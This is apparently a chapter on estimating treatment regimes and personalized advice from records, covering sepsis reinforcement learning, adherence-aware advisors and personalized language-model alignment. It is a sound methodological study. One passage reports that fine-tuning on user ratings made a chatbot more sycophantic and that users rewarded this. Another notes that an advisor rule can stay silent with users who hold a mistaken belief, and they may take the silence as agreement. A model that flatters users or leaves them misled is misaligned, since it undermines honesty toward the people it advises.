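*A-learning* (short for "advantage learning") models only the effect of treating. The doubly robust version also uses a model of who got treated and a model of outcomes without treatment, but only one of those two has to be correct. When it moves back to an earlier stage, it keeps each person's actual outcome and adds what the person would have gained from the best later action. On the same 500 records, it set the thresholds at 269 and 353.

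*Weighting* needs no outcome model. The analyst lists candidate regimes, such as "treat below c₁, then below c₂", and estimates the value of each one from the people whose actions happened to match it at every decision:

V̂(d) = (1/n) Σ 1{person i's actions all match d} · Yᵢ / Πⱼ P(Aᵢⱼ | Hᵢⱼ).

Weighting the few people who followed the regime by the inverse probability of their actions lets them represent similar people who didn't. Doubly robust weighting adds an outcome model, which recovers some information from people who followed the regime only partway.

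The table shows how the methods performed with 500 patients. The correct thresholds are 250 and 360. The last column gives the share of new patients for whom the learned rules were right at both decisions.

| Method | What must be correct | Average thresholds | Standard deviations | Right at both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Outcome model at every stage | 198 and 319 | 26 and 18 | 91% |
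| Doubly robust A-learning | Model of the effect, and either the treatment model or the model of untreated outcomes | 248 and 359 | 13 and 13 | 98% |
| Weighting | Treatment model, and candidates that include the best regime | 284 and 399 | 94 and 73 | – |
| Doubly robust weighting | Treatment or outcome model, and candidates that include the best regime | 224 and 365 | 80 and 25 | 94% |
| Causal trees | Treatment model | – | – | 90% |

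Q-learning's rules were right for 91% of patients despite the wrong thresholds, because few patients had counts between the wrong threshold and the right one. Mistakes there also did little harm, since treatment has only a small effect near the threshold. A-learning did best, but Wang and Tom had given it the correct formulas for the effect of treatment and the probability of receiving it, which an analyst with real records wouldn't know.

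Wang and Tom removed part of that advantage in a harder simulation with three decisions, where the best rules for the first two combined two measurements in ways that A-learning's formula couldn't express. With data from 100 patients, A-learning's rules were right at all three decisions for 38% of new patients, and those from causal trees for 22%. With 1,000 patients, causal trees overtook A-learning, at 69% against 65%. Outcome weighted learning, the classification method described earlier for single decisions, reached at most 44%. Doubly robust weighting gave such unreliable results that they left it out of the comparison.

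Backward methods can also spread errors, because a bad rule for the last decision distorts the outcomes used to learn the rule for the decision before it. Williams, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes from Longitudinal Data*, reduce this risk by calculating a doubly robust pseudo-outcome at every decision, starting with the last. They used this method to learn when to raise the weekly dose of buprenorphine-naloxone, a medication for opioid addiction, during the first six weeks of treatment. They estimated that fewer patients would return to regular opioid use under the learned rule than under one defined by clinicians. The estimate came from existing data, not from testing the rule on new patients.

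### How overlap runs out

Suppose the sleep advisor makes ten decisions about each user, with two options each time, and people in the records chose each option half the time. The chance that someone's choices match a given regime at all ten decisions is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. With 10,000 records, only about ten people would match. If six of them slept well, the estimated value would be 60% with a standard error of about 15 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a good regime from a mediocre one.

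When most people make the same choices, common regimes are easier to evaluate and unusual ones nearly impossible. If 90% of people take the usual option at each of ten decisions, about 3,500 of 10,000 people will match the regime that always recommends it. About 390 will match a regime that recommends a different option at one particular decision. Only one person in ten billion would match a regime that departs from the usual option every time.

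Q-learning doesn't need people who followed a rule at every decision, since each regression uses everyone who reached that decision. But when few people with a given history took an action, the estimate for that action depends mainly on the form chosen for the model, and the analyst has little data to check it against. Records can therefore support small changes to current practice much better than a new plan.

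### What researchers have learned from records

As of October 2020, Mahar and colleagues had found 63 studies that used observational data to compare or optimize treatment regimes. Only 18 mainly aimed to answer a clinical question. The other 45 used real records to demonstrate a statistical method. The most common subjects were HIV (27 studies), cancer (eight), and diabetes (six).

HIV suits these methods because doctors monitor it for years with a standard blood test, and typical questions are simple, such as how low the CD4 count should fall before treatment starts. The clinical studies tended to be larger, with a median of 9,793 participants compared with 2,604 in the methodological ones. Reporting was poor in both groups, and only eight of the 63 studies explained how they handled missing data, evaluated their models, selected variables and tested the sensitivity of their results.

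Mahar and colleagues attribute the shortage of clinical studies to the conditions for identification. In cancer care, for example, new drugs change practice so quickly that old records describe treatment sequences doctors no longer use. AI advice has the same problem, because developers often replace the model that gives it. They suggest that records are most useful for simple questions about well-defined actions. These include how long someone should try relaxation before taking the course, but not what a chatbot should write in each of its next twenty replies.

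### Reinforcement learning for sepsis

The best-known attempt to learn a long sequence of decisions from records dealt with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes, but they have little evidence about which doses are best.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) applied reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that includes Q-learning. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system analysed the records of 96,000 American patients. It assigned each four-hour period of a patient's stay to one of 750 states and chose among 25 dose combinations. Its developers reported that its choices had a reliably higher average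 value than the doctors'. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest when the doses given matched its recommendations.

Neither result is strong evidence, for reasons that Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had explained in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* a few months earlier. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the co-authors. They learned a similar policy (the term for a regime in reinforcement learning) from the records of 19,275 patients and examined how well such records could evaluate it:

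- Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always giving the most common treatment matched only 167.
- One weighting method ranked never treating anyone above all the other policies, including the doctors' own. The only patients who match that policy are those who needed no treatment, and they are healthier than the rest.
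- Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the learned policy, but the same was true for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, which produces this pattern whatever the policy.

The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher. The recommendations were unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the sorting of patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one only 26% of the time.

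Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in most of its 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors. They also built their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

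Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave on average, so it had not simply learned to do nothing. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommended a treatment that more than 5% of patients had received. They said giving no drugs scored highly because the weighting then keeps only the healthiest patients.

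The reply rebuts the charge that the system does nothing. But it concedes that a policy can score well because of which patients happened to be treated as it recommends, and this weakens the evidence for the AI Clinician too. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

Later systems are meant to stay closer to the data. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes an algorithm designed to avoid assigning values to actions that don't appear in the records. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes likely treatments, and a second model picks the one with the best estimated long-term result. The language model writes its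 explanation afterwards, so the explanation can't influence the treatment. This approach makes a policy easier to evaluate, but it can't discover a treatment that doctors never tried.

Evaluation still relies mostly on old records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) measures, among other things, how often its policy agrees with doctors, because its researchers do not test on live patients. Agreement can show that a policy is conventional, but not that it saves lives. Other studies test policies directly on simulated patients. In *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one learning method gave the lowest organ-failure scores when it fitted a policy to each patient. Its policies for groups of similar patients did worse than a single policy for everyone, so a partly personalized policy isn't always better than a shared one.

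Confounding is at least as serious a problem as the lack of matching patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* advises readers of such studies to ask whether the AI had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. But Rhee (2026) uses the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* to show that even recorded traits can mislead. The learned policy chose drugs that prevent blood clots, and its reward depended mainly on patients' disability three months later.

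The policy seemed to improve on the doctors' average reward by 0.0069, or by 0.0101 if the reward also penalized early worsening. When Rhee subtracted the part of each outcome that the patient's condition on admission predicted, the 0.0101 advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. Most of the apparent improvement had come from differences in how ill patients were to begin with. The subtraction may also remove some of the drugs' real effect (up to 27%, by Rhee's cautious estimate), so the result doesn't show that the doctors' choices were the best possible.

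### Randomizing more than once

A *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (SMART) randomizes people again at later decisions, with options that depend on how they have responded so far. This guarantees sequential ignorability and overlap for every regime the trial includes.

Suppose 500 people in a SMART start with relaxation. At four weeks, 200 sleep well and 300 sleep badly. The trial randomly assigns 150 of the 300 to the course and the rest to carry on as before. At the end, 180 of the 200 still sleep well, and 75 of the 150 on the course now do too. Those 75 count twice, because the 150 people on the course represent all 300 who slept badly. The value of "relaxation, then the course if needed" is therefore (180 + 2 × 75)/500 = 66%. Because the trial assigned the course at random, the analyst doesn't have to model who chose it or why.

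STAR*D, a large American depression trial, followed a similar plan. Everyone started on the antidepressant citalopram. Those who didn't improve enough could say whether they preferred to switch treatments or add one, and the trial then randomized them among the options that matched their preference. Those who still hadn't improved moved on to another randomized stage. Wang and Tom analysed whether it was better to switch or add, using 815 participants at the first decision and 329 at the second. Patients' preferences partly determined this choice, so the comparison could still be confounded, and some of the methods needed a model of how the choice was made.

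In Wang and Tom's final analysis, Q-learning, A-learning and doubly robust weighting all recommended adding a treatment at the first decision, and switching at the second only if symptoms were getting worse quickly. But they had picked the cut-off for "quickly" after looking at the same data. When they changed the outcome to another standard depression scale, switching was recommended for more participants at the second decision.

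SMARTs are expensive and complicated to run. Mahar and colleagues note that some researchers therefore suggest using records first to decide which regimes to test in a trial. For some questions, such as how long to delay a treatment, a trial may also be impractical or unethical.

When an advisor makes many small decisions, designers can use a *micro-randomized trial*, which randomizes the same person dozens or hundreds of times. A sleep app could randomly decide each evening whether to send a reminder, then record when the person goes to bed. With 100 people over 30 days, this gives 3,000 randomized decisions, and the designers can check whether reminders work better after a bad night or stop working after a week. The trial is best at measuring effects on the same evening. To learn which pattern of reminders leads to good sleep after a year, the designers would also need a longer follow-up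 and one of the methods for sequences of decisions.

### Learning how an AI system should help

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used Q-learning to choose which kind of AI assistance to give. The algorithm learned offline, meaning from stored data, without trying out actions on people as it learned. Participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose the better of two sets of exercises for each. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both only on request.

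The training data came from 142 people who received these kinds of help almost at random, which made the risk of confounding much lower than in ordinary records. The researchers chose the sample size using a calculator for micro-randomized trials. They then learned policies for two objectives: how accurate the current answer was, and how much the person learned, measured by how well they later answered similar questions without help. Each policy took into account the topic, the person's knowledge, whether the AI was right, and the person's *need for cognition* (how much someone tends to enjoy effortful thinking).

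| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Learned policies | Accuracy; learning | Accuracy; learning; both combined |
| Comparison policies | Always a recommendation with an explanation | The same; always an explanation only; random help |
| Effect on accuracy | Accuracy policy beat the comparison policy | Accuracy policy beat all three comparison policies |
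| Effect on learning | Learning policy beat the accuracy policy only among people with a low need for cognition | No significant overall difference between policies |

In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition answered 75% of questions correctly with help from the accuracy policy and about 59% without help. The AI's own recommendations were right 71% of the time. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition also did better than the AI, answering 77% of questions correctly compared with its 73%.

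These gains depended on information that a real advisor wouldn't have. The accuracy policy had access to whether the AI's recommendation was correct, and it often withheld help when the recommendation was wrong. A real system would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that their simplification is unrealistic.

The accuracy policy also considered only the current question, so its success isn't evidence that the algorithm can plan ahead. The objective of helping people learn did require considering later results, but on that measure the learned policy never did significantly better than always giving a recommendation with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the signal in the data was weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much. They also gave people fewer practice questions in the second experiment, which may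 have left too little opportunity to learn.

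## Building the learned objective into a conversational advisor

So far the sleep advisor has chosen from a short list of recommendations, such as the schedule or relaxation. A chatbot instead chooses the whole text of its reply. Two users who both get the schedule may read replies that differ in length, tone and reasons, and the same reply almost never occurs twice. An analyst therefore can't compare people who read a particular text with people who didn't, and has to estimate the effects of features that many texts share, such as what a reply recommends or how direct it is.

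### Features that travel together

Suppose a chatbot advises day workers, who all follow its recommendations, and its tone doesn't affect their sleep. With the schedule, 60% of them sleep well, compared with 40% with relaxation. The chatbot recommends the schedule in 80% of its direct replies and 20% of its gentle ones, and relaxation in the rest. Of the people who get a direct reply, 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56% sleep well, compared with 44% of those who get a gentle one. An analyst who compared the two tones would attribute the 12-point difference to directness, when it is due to the direct replies recommending the schedule more often.

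Comparing direct and gentle replies that recommend the same act gives the right answer, zero. But a text has many other features, and the analyst may not know which ones matter. Adjusting for the whole text through its *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text, does not solve this problem because the embedding also encodes directness. Texts with the same embedding are either all direct or all not direct, so there is no overlap between direct and gentle replies.

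Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, propose a compromise:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the feature of interest.
2. Generate versions of each text with that feature turned up by different amounts. Other features usually change too.
3. Measure how strongly each version expresses the feature, and keep the strongest and weakest fifths.
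4. Predict each number in the embedding from the feature and subtract the prediction. The remainder contains less information about the feature, which restores some overlap.
5. Adjust for the remainder with the R-learner.

They prove that the bias in the estimated effect is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the other features still differ between high and low versions after the adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome responds to those features.

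Feldman and colleagues tested the method with simulated outcomes on 607,500 texts generated from council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit comments. Adjusting for the remainder gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the full embedding. However, they simulated the outcomes from the remainder, so nothing the subtraction removed could affect the outcomes.

In the sleep example, the subtraction would remove part of the recommendation, because direct replies recommend the schedule more often and predicting the embedding from directness captures some of that difference. A linear regression on the remainder would still attribute all 12 points to directness. The bound accounts for this, since δ is large when the recommended act changes with the tone, but an analyst can't determine δ from the data. A chatbot's designers can avoid the problem more simply by choosing the act and the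 tone separately at random when both acts are reasonable, and logging both choices.

### Training a language model on outcomes

Developers could also train a chatbot on what happened after people read its texts, instead of on ratings. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows how confounding enters such training. In its example, holiday rentals with "affordable" in the listing title get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on those bookings may then call a luxury villa affordable.

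Loghmani tested this on a question-and-answer site for academics, where answers posted on Mondays score higher, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small model to imitate the answers. The model used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its answers. Loghmani then trained it further with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse responses, and the share rose to 21.2%. The training data favored Monday answers only slightly, since in pairs with one Monday answer, that answer scored higher 52% of the time.

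Observational outcomes can still be informative. The news site Upworthy had run thousands of experiments comparing headlines for the same story. Loghmani trained one model on the experimental comparisons and another on a single headline from each experiment with its click rate, as if no experiment had taken place. On a measure of ranking accuracy where guessing scores 0.5, the experimental model scored 0.82 on new pairs of headlines and the observational model scored 0.74. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, because the observational model was also trained on only about a quarter as many headlines.

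Held-out records were a poor basis for deciding how to train the observational model. The model did best on them with a weaker complexity penalty than the one that worked best on the experimental comparisons, presumably because the held-out records contained the same seasonal patterns as the training data.

Loghmani's correction, *DeconfoundLM*, assumes that the outcome is a sum,

y = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise.

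It estimates h, subtracts it from each outcome, and trains the reward model on the rest. Loghmani estimated h with an instrumental variable and tested the method on sports headlines with artificial scores. A headline's score was its sentiment (how positive it sounded) plus 0.1 times its topic's popularity, plus noise. In one setting, popularity depended only on which teams the headline mentioned. In the other, it also fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, so positive headlines scored slightly lower overall even though sentiment itself raised the score. The table shows the average sentiment of the trained models' headlines.

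| Training signal | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity falls with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Observed score | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Observed score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Score corrected by DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The correction nearly matched training on the true signal, but Loghmani had written the simulation to fit the method's assumptions. Popularity was the only confounder, the data included it, and its effect was added to the effect of the text. A sleep advisor's logs may contain no measure of motivation, and DeconfoundLM can't subtract the effect of an unrecorded confounder. Subtraction also fails if a confounder changes how well a text works, for example if blunt advice helps motivated people and discourages others.

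### Giving advice and following it

Recommending the schedule has a different effect from following it. Suppose half the users who get this advice follow it, which raises their chance of sleeping well by 20 percentage points, and the rest carry on as before. The advice then raises the share sleeping well by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. An experiment that randomizes the advice measures this 10-point effect even if nobody records who followed it. Comparing followers with everyone else wouldn't reliably give the 20-point effect, because followers may be more motivated.

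The action that helps most when followed may therefore not be the best one to recommend. If only 30% of users would keep to the schedule, recommending it gains 6 points on average. If a fixed wake-up time alone helps by just 12 points but 80% would keep to it, recommending that gains 9.6 points.

Partial adherence can even make good advice harmful. Suppose a two-step plan first shortens a person's time in bed and then lengthens it again. People who do both steps have a 60% chance of sleeping well, those who do neither have 40%, and those who stop after the first have 10%. If a person follows each step with probability θ, their chance of sleeping well is

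40(1 − θ) + θ[60θ + 10(1 − θ)] = 40 − 30θ + 50θ²,

in per cent. This is below 40% whenever θ is between 0 and 0.6, so people who follow the plan half the time would do better with no advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this problem for sequences of decisions. In their model, what a person actually does is a mixture,

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base,

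where π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is the person's habit and θ is adherence. They prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where recommending the policy that would be best under perfect adherence does worse than habit by an arbitrarily large amount. If θ and the person's habits are known, standard methods can efficiently find the best policy to recommend.

To apply this model to the sleep plan, an advisor's designers need to know more than the average adherence rate. If half the users always followed the plan and half never did, 50% would sleep well. If every user followed each step half the time, independently, only 37.5% would. The basic model fits the second case, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open whether their result extends to random adherence that persists over time. Designers should find out whether people skip individual steps or abandon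 whole plans.

Some field evidence suggests that adjusting advice helps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite an experiment in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes and workers often chose others. When the company changed the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to overrule them, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. People may also have good reasons not to follow advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe merchants whose changes to a forecast lowered profits overall but raised them on growing products.

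A conversational advisor can ask users which steps seem manageable and what they intend to do anyway. It can also recommend the fixed wake-up time but explain that the full schedule works better for people who keep to it, so users who could manage the schedule still hear about it.

### Speaking only when it helps

Advice also takes time to read and can be annoying. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, add the option of saying nothing and subtract a penalty β from the reward for each piece of advice. They prove that the best advisor under this penalty speaks only if advising now, and as well as possible afterwards, gains at least β over staying silent until the end.

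The advisor was tested on two simulated players of a game in which a bird flies past walls and collects stars. One player chased stars and the other avoided walls, and both followed most kinds of advice 90% of the time. With β = 0.3, the advisor gave the star-chaser almost no advice in the first part of the game, which had many stars and few walls. It rarely advised the wall-avoider in the middle part, which was nearly all walls. The advisor therefore learned to help each player where they were weak, but the players' habits were fixed and much simpler than those of real people.

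Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, consider experts who make a decision h before seeing an AI recommendation ŷ. If y is the correct answer, V is the loss from a decision and p is the chance that the expert accepts the recommendation, the expected loss is

p · V(y, ŷ) + (1 − p) · V(y, h) + α · 1{ŷ ≠ h},

where α is the cost of dealing with a contradiction. The advisor should contradict the expert only if p times the expected improvement exceeds α. Suppose a user plans to try relaxation, the schedule would be 20 points better, and disagreement costs the equivalent of 3 points. The advisor should speak up if the user has a 50% chance of accepting, since the expected gain is 10 points, but not if the chance is 10%.

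Wolczynski and colleagues compared advisors using real datasets and simulated human behaviour. Advisors based on this formula either added more value than the alternatives or avoided making experts' decisions worse. Advisors trained only to be accurate caused the largest losses. The method needs data on how each expert decides and when they accept advice. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest collecting this data in a trial period without real consequences.

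Under this rule, the advisor will tend not to correct the users who are most attached to a mistaken belief, because they are the least likely to accept a correction. In the formula, withholding advice is the same as recommending what the person already planned, and a user who asked for an opinion may well take silence as agreement. Designers can reduce this risk by setting a low α when mistakes are serious.

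### Ways to personalize the replies

Once designers have learned something about a user's objective, they need to make it influence what the chatbot writes. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews many methods for doing this. The main approaches differ in where they put the information about the user.

| Approach | How it changes replies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
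| Description in the prompt | The developer adds the user's traits or aims to the model's instructions | Irrelevant details can crowd out relevant ones |
| Memory | The system saves information from earlier conversations and retrieves what seems relevant | It may retrieve the wrong information or miss a change |
| Activation steering | A program adds a vector to the model's internal activations to strengthen some quality | Other qualities may change too |
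| Fine-tuning for a user or group | Training changes the model's parameters or learns a code for each user | It needs suitable examples, and few users supply many |
| Person-specific reward | A program scores replies using the user's own weights | The scores are only as good as the weights and ratings |

These approaches can be combined. For example, a developer can use a person-specific reward to pick the best of several replies or to fine-tune the model that writes them. Guan and colleagues describe a common form of this reward that scores a reply with a weighted sum, as in the personal reward models described earlier. Each term is the reply's rating on a quality, such as practicality, multiplied by a weight from −1 to 1 for how much the user dislikes or likes that quality.

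The ratings could instead be estimated effects of the recommended act. For the day worker with a family, the schedule raises the chance of sleeping well by 0.20 and reduces family evenings by 0.15. With a weight of 0.6 on sleep, a reply that persuades this person to follow the schedule is worth 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 more than one that changes nothing. If the person has a 50% chance of following it, the difference is 0.03. A reward based only on the text could give the maximum score to a clear, practical reply that recommends the wrong act.

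### Matching people's stated values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared several of these approaches. They used a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about each of 19 values, such as security, achievement and concern for others. They selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible from among 959 Americans who had answered it. They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict.

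For each request, their program scores each value by multiplying its relevance (0, 0.5 or 1) by how much the user cares about it compared with the user's average. It then prompts the model to emphasize the two highest-scoring values and play down relevant values that matter less to the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried this prompt alone, with activation steering, and with DPO fine-tuning of a small add-on module for each value. Another language model rated which values the replies expressed. The table shows how well those ratings correlated with the user's own ranking.

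| Method | Correlation with the user's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

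Demographic information barely helped, and selecting relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile. With the best method, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value the user ranked highest. It was generally lowest for people who cared most about power, status or achievement, perhaps because models usually give cautious, prosocial advice.

People noticed less of a change than these correlations suggest. In a separate check, 51 participants rated on a six-point scale how strongly replies expressed the selected values. The average was 4.44 without personalization and 4.62 with the selected values in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not run this check on the fine-tuned model. Like the earlier questionnaire about attitudes to medication, this one doesn't show what trade-offs a person would accept.

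### What people prefer in blind conversations

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization on the people whose data had trained it. An earlier study had 1,500 people rate chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four versions of the language model Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. They discussed a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional well-being.

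| Version | Favourite after the first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic version (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with a code for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Fine-tuning helped, but most of the gain came from pooled ratings. Learning a code for each user added only about 1.5 points, perhaps because a pooled model can already respond to what users reveal in their prompts.

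Much of the difference between versions came from length. For every extra 100 characters in a first reply, the odds that a participant chose it were 1.57 times as high. The version with a user description gave the shortest replies, and after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose that version. The version with personal codes still had an advantage over the generic one.

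Fine-tuning also made the model more sycophantic (by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale) and more inclined to act like a friend (by 0.63 points on a ten-point scale). Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits, even after adjustment for length. A model that learns to please a particular person may therefore learn to flatter them.

Describing the user in the prompt helped in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study but not in Kirk and colleagues' study. The best prompts in the first study included only the values relevant to the question, whereas those in the second used demographic information or a general summary of the user. The first study measured how well replies matched the values people had reported, and the second measured how much people liked the replies. Neither tracked whether users' lives went better. A reply could match the choir singer's love of company,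 please her, and still recommend a bedtime that makes her leave the choir.

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing each participant, as developers often do to save money. On average, the simulated users' preferences for the four versions closely matched those of the real people. But when the simulated users held their own conversations, they picked the real person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when they read the real person's conversations, they picked it only 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69% of cases.

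## Testing whether individual advice beats common advice

To find out whether individual advice leaves people better off, the designers of the sleep advisor have to compare how people sleep under the individualized rule with how they sleep under an alternative. How good the rule looks depends on the alternative they choose.

### Choosing the comparison

In the first set of records, where people and their doctors chose the advice, 410 of the 1,000 people slept well. The table compares this result with those of other ways of advising the same people.

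| How people get their advice | Sleep well | Advantage of the individualized rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 41% | +15 points |
| A coin flip for each person | 46% | +10 points |
| The schedule for everyone | 48% | +8 points |
| The individualized rule | 56% | – |

The rule beats usual practice by 15 points. Telling everyone to follow the schedule would achieve 7 of those points, and the other 8 come from giving different people different advice. A trial against usual practice can show that an advisor is useful, but not that it needs information about its users.

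Kapelner, Bleich and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine With Software*, consider two baselines for a rule that chooses between two treatments. One assigns treatments by coin flip, and the other gives everyone the treatment with the better average. They call beating the second the "gold standard", but they recommend the coin flip when no treatment is clearly better on average, because the stricter comparison needs more data. The coin flip is too weak a baseline here, because a rule that gave everyone the schedule would beat it by 2 points without using any traits.

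Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, use the stricter baseline. They define the personalization effect as

ψ = (highest V(d) of any rule d) − (highest V(a) of any single action a),

where V is the value, and the rules come from a class that the analyst chooses. In the sleep example, ψ is 56 − 48 = 8 points. It can be zero even when effects vary a lot, because the same action may be best for everyone. A rule learned from limited data can also do worse than the best single action, since it takes more data to find the best action for each kind of person than the best one overall.

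### Scoring a rule on old records

Before running a trial, designers can estimate a rule's value from records of people who got their advice in some other way. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this *off-policy evaluation*. The simplest method is the weighting used earlier for treatment regimes, applied to one decision:

V̂(d) = (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} · Yᵢ / P(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).

One shift worker in the first set of records did relaxation exercises and slept well, so Y = 1. The rule recommends relaxation to shift workers, so this record counts. A quarter of shift workers chose relaxation, so the record contributes 1/0.25 = 4. As before, the 50 shift workers like this one contribute 200 in total. A quarter of day workers chose the schedule, and the 90 of them who slept well contribute 360. Everyone else contributes zero, so the estimate is 560/1,000 = 56%, which is correct.

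The doubly robust version starts from an outcome model's prediction, μ̂, and uses the weights only to correct its errors:

V̂(d) = (1/n) Σ [μ̂(Xᵢ, d(Xᵢ)) + 1{Aᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} / P(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) · (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ, d(Xᵢ)))].

Suppose the model predicts that 40% of shift workers sleep well with relaxation, when the truth is 50%. The same shift worker then contributes 0.4 + 4 × (1 − 0.4) = 2.8. One who did relaxation exercises and slept badly contributes 0.4 + 4 × (0 − 0.4) = −1.2, and each of the 300 who followed the schedule contributes 0.4. Even with the model's error, the average over all 400 is correct at 0.5, and the standard error for shift workers is about a quarter smaller than with weighting alone.

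Li and Brunskill apply the doubly robust formula directly to the difference between a rule and the best single action. When the rule recommends that action to someone, that person's terms cancel. In the sleep example, all the day workers drop out, so the estimate depends only on the shift workers.

The test divides the data into six parts so that it doesn't score a rule on the records that produced it. It uses three parts to learn the rule and the best single action, two to fit the outcome and choice models, and one to compute the score. It then swaps the parts' roles, repeats the process with new random divisions, and combines the results.

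| Data | People | Options | Estimated gain from personalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job training, with some wages altered | 10,214 | Training or none | About $10 a week |
| Chronic depression | 647 | A drug, psychotherapy or both | Not significant |
| Online courses | 199,517 | Several behavioural prompts or none | 0.18 points more completion, not significant |
| Jokes | 48,447 | Ten jokes | 0.13 on a five-point scale |

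Dividing the data repeatedly matters because when Li and Brunskill split the depression data into halves just once, 8% of the random splits showed a significant benefit that was probably false.

Part of the gain in job training comes from altered data, in which the wages of 18- and 19-year-olds were changed to make the programme bad for them. The only clear gain in unaltered data concerned taste in jokes, where the recorded traits were each person's ratings of 90 other jokes. It may be easier to individualize advice about what people like than about what helps them, but four datasets are too few to establish that.

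A negative result means only that the data contain little evidence that the kinds of rules the analyst tried beat common advice. The proof that the test rarely gives false positives assumes that one action is best on average. That assumption fails when two actions tie because their effects on different groups cancel, which is when individual advice would be most useful. The test is also poorly suited to very large sets of options, such as all the replies a chatbot could write.

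### When the records favour the wrong advice

Both estimators assume that no confounder is missing. In the records with hidden motivation, weighting gives the following values.

| Advice | Value estimated from the records | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule for everyone | 60.0% | 48% |
| Relaxation for everyone | 32.0% | 44% |
| The schedule for day workers, relaxation for shift workers | 58.4% | 56% |

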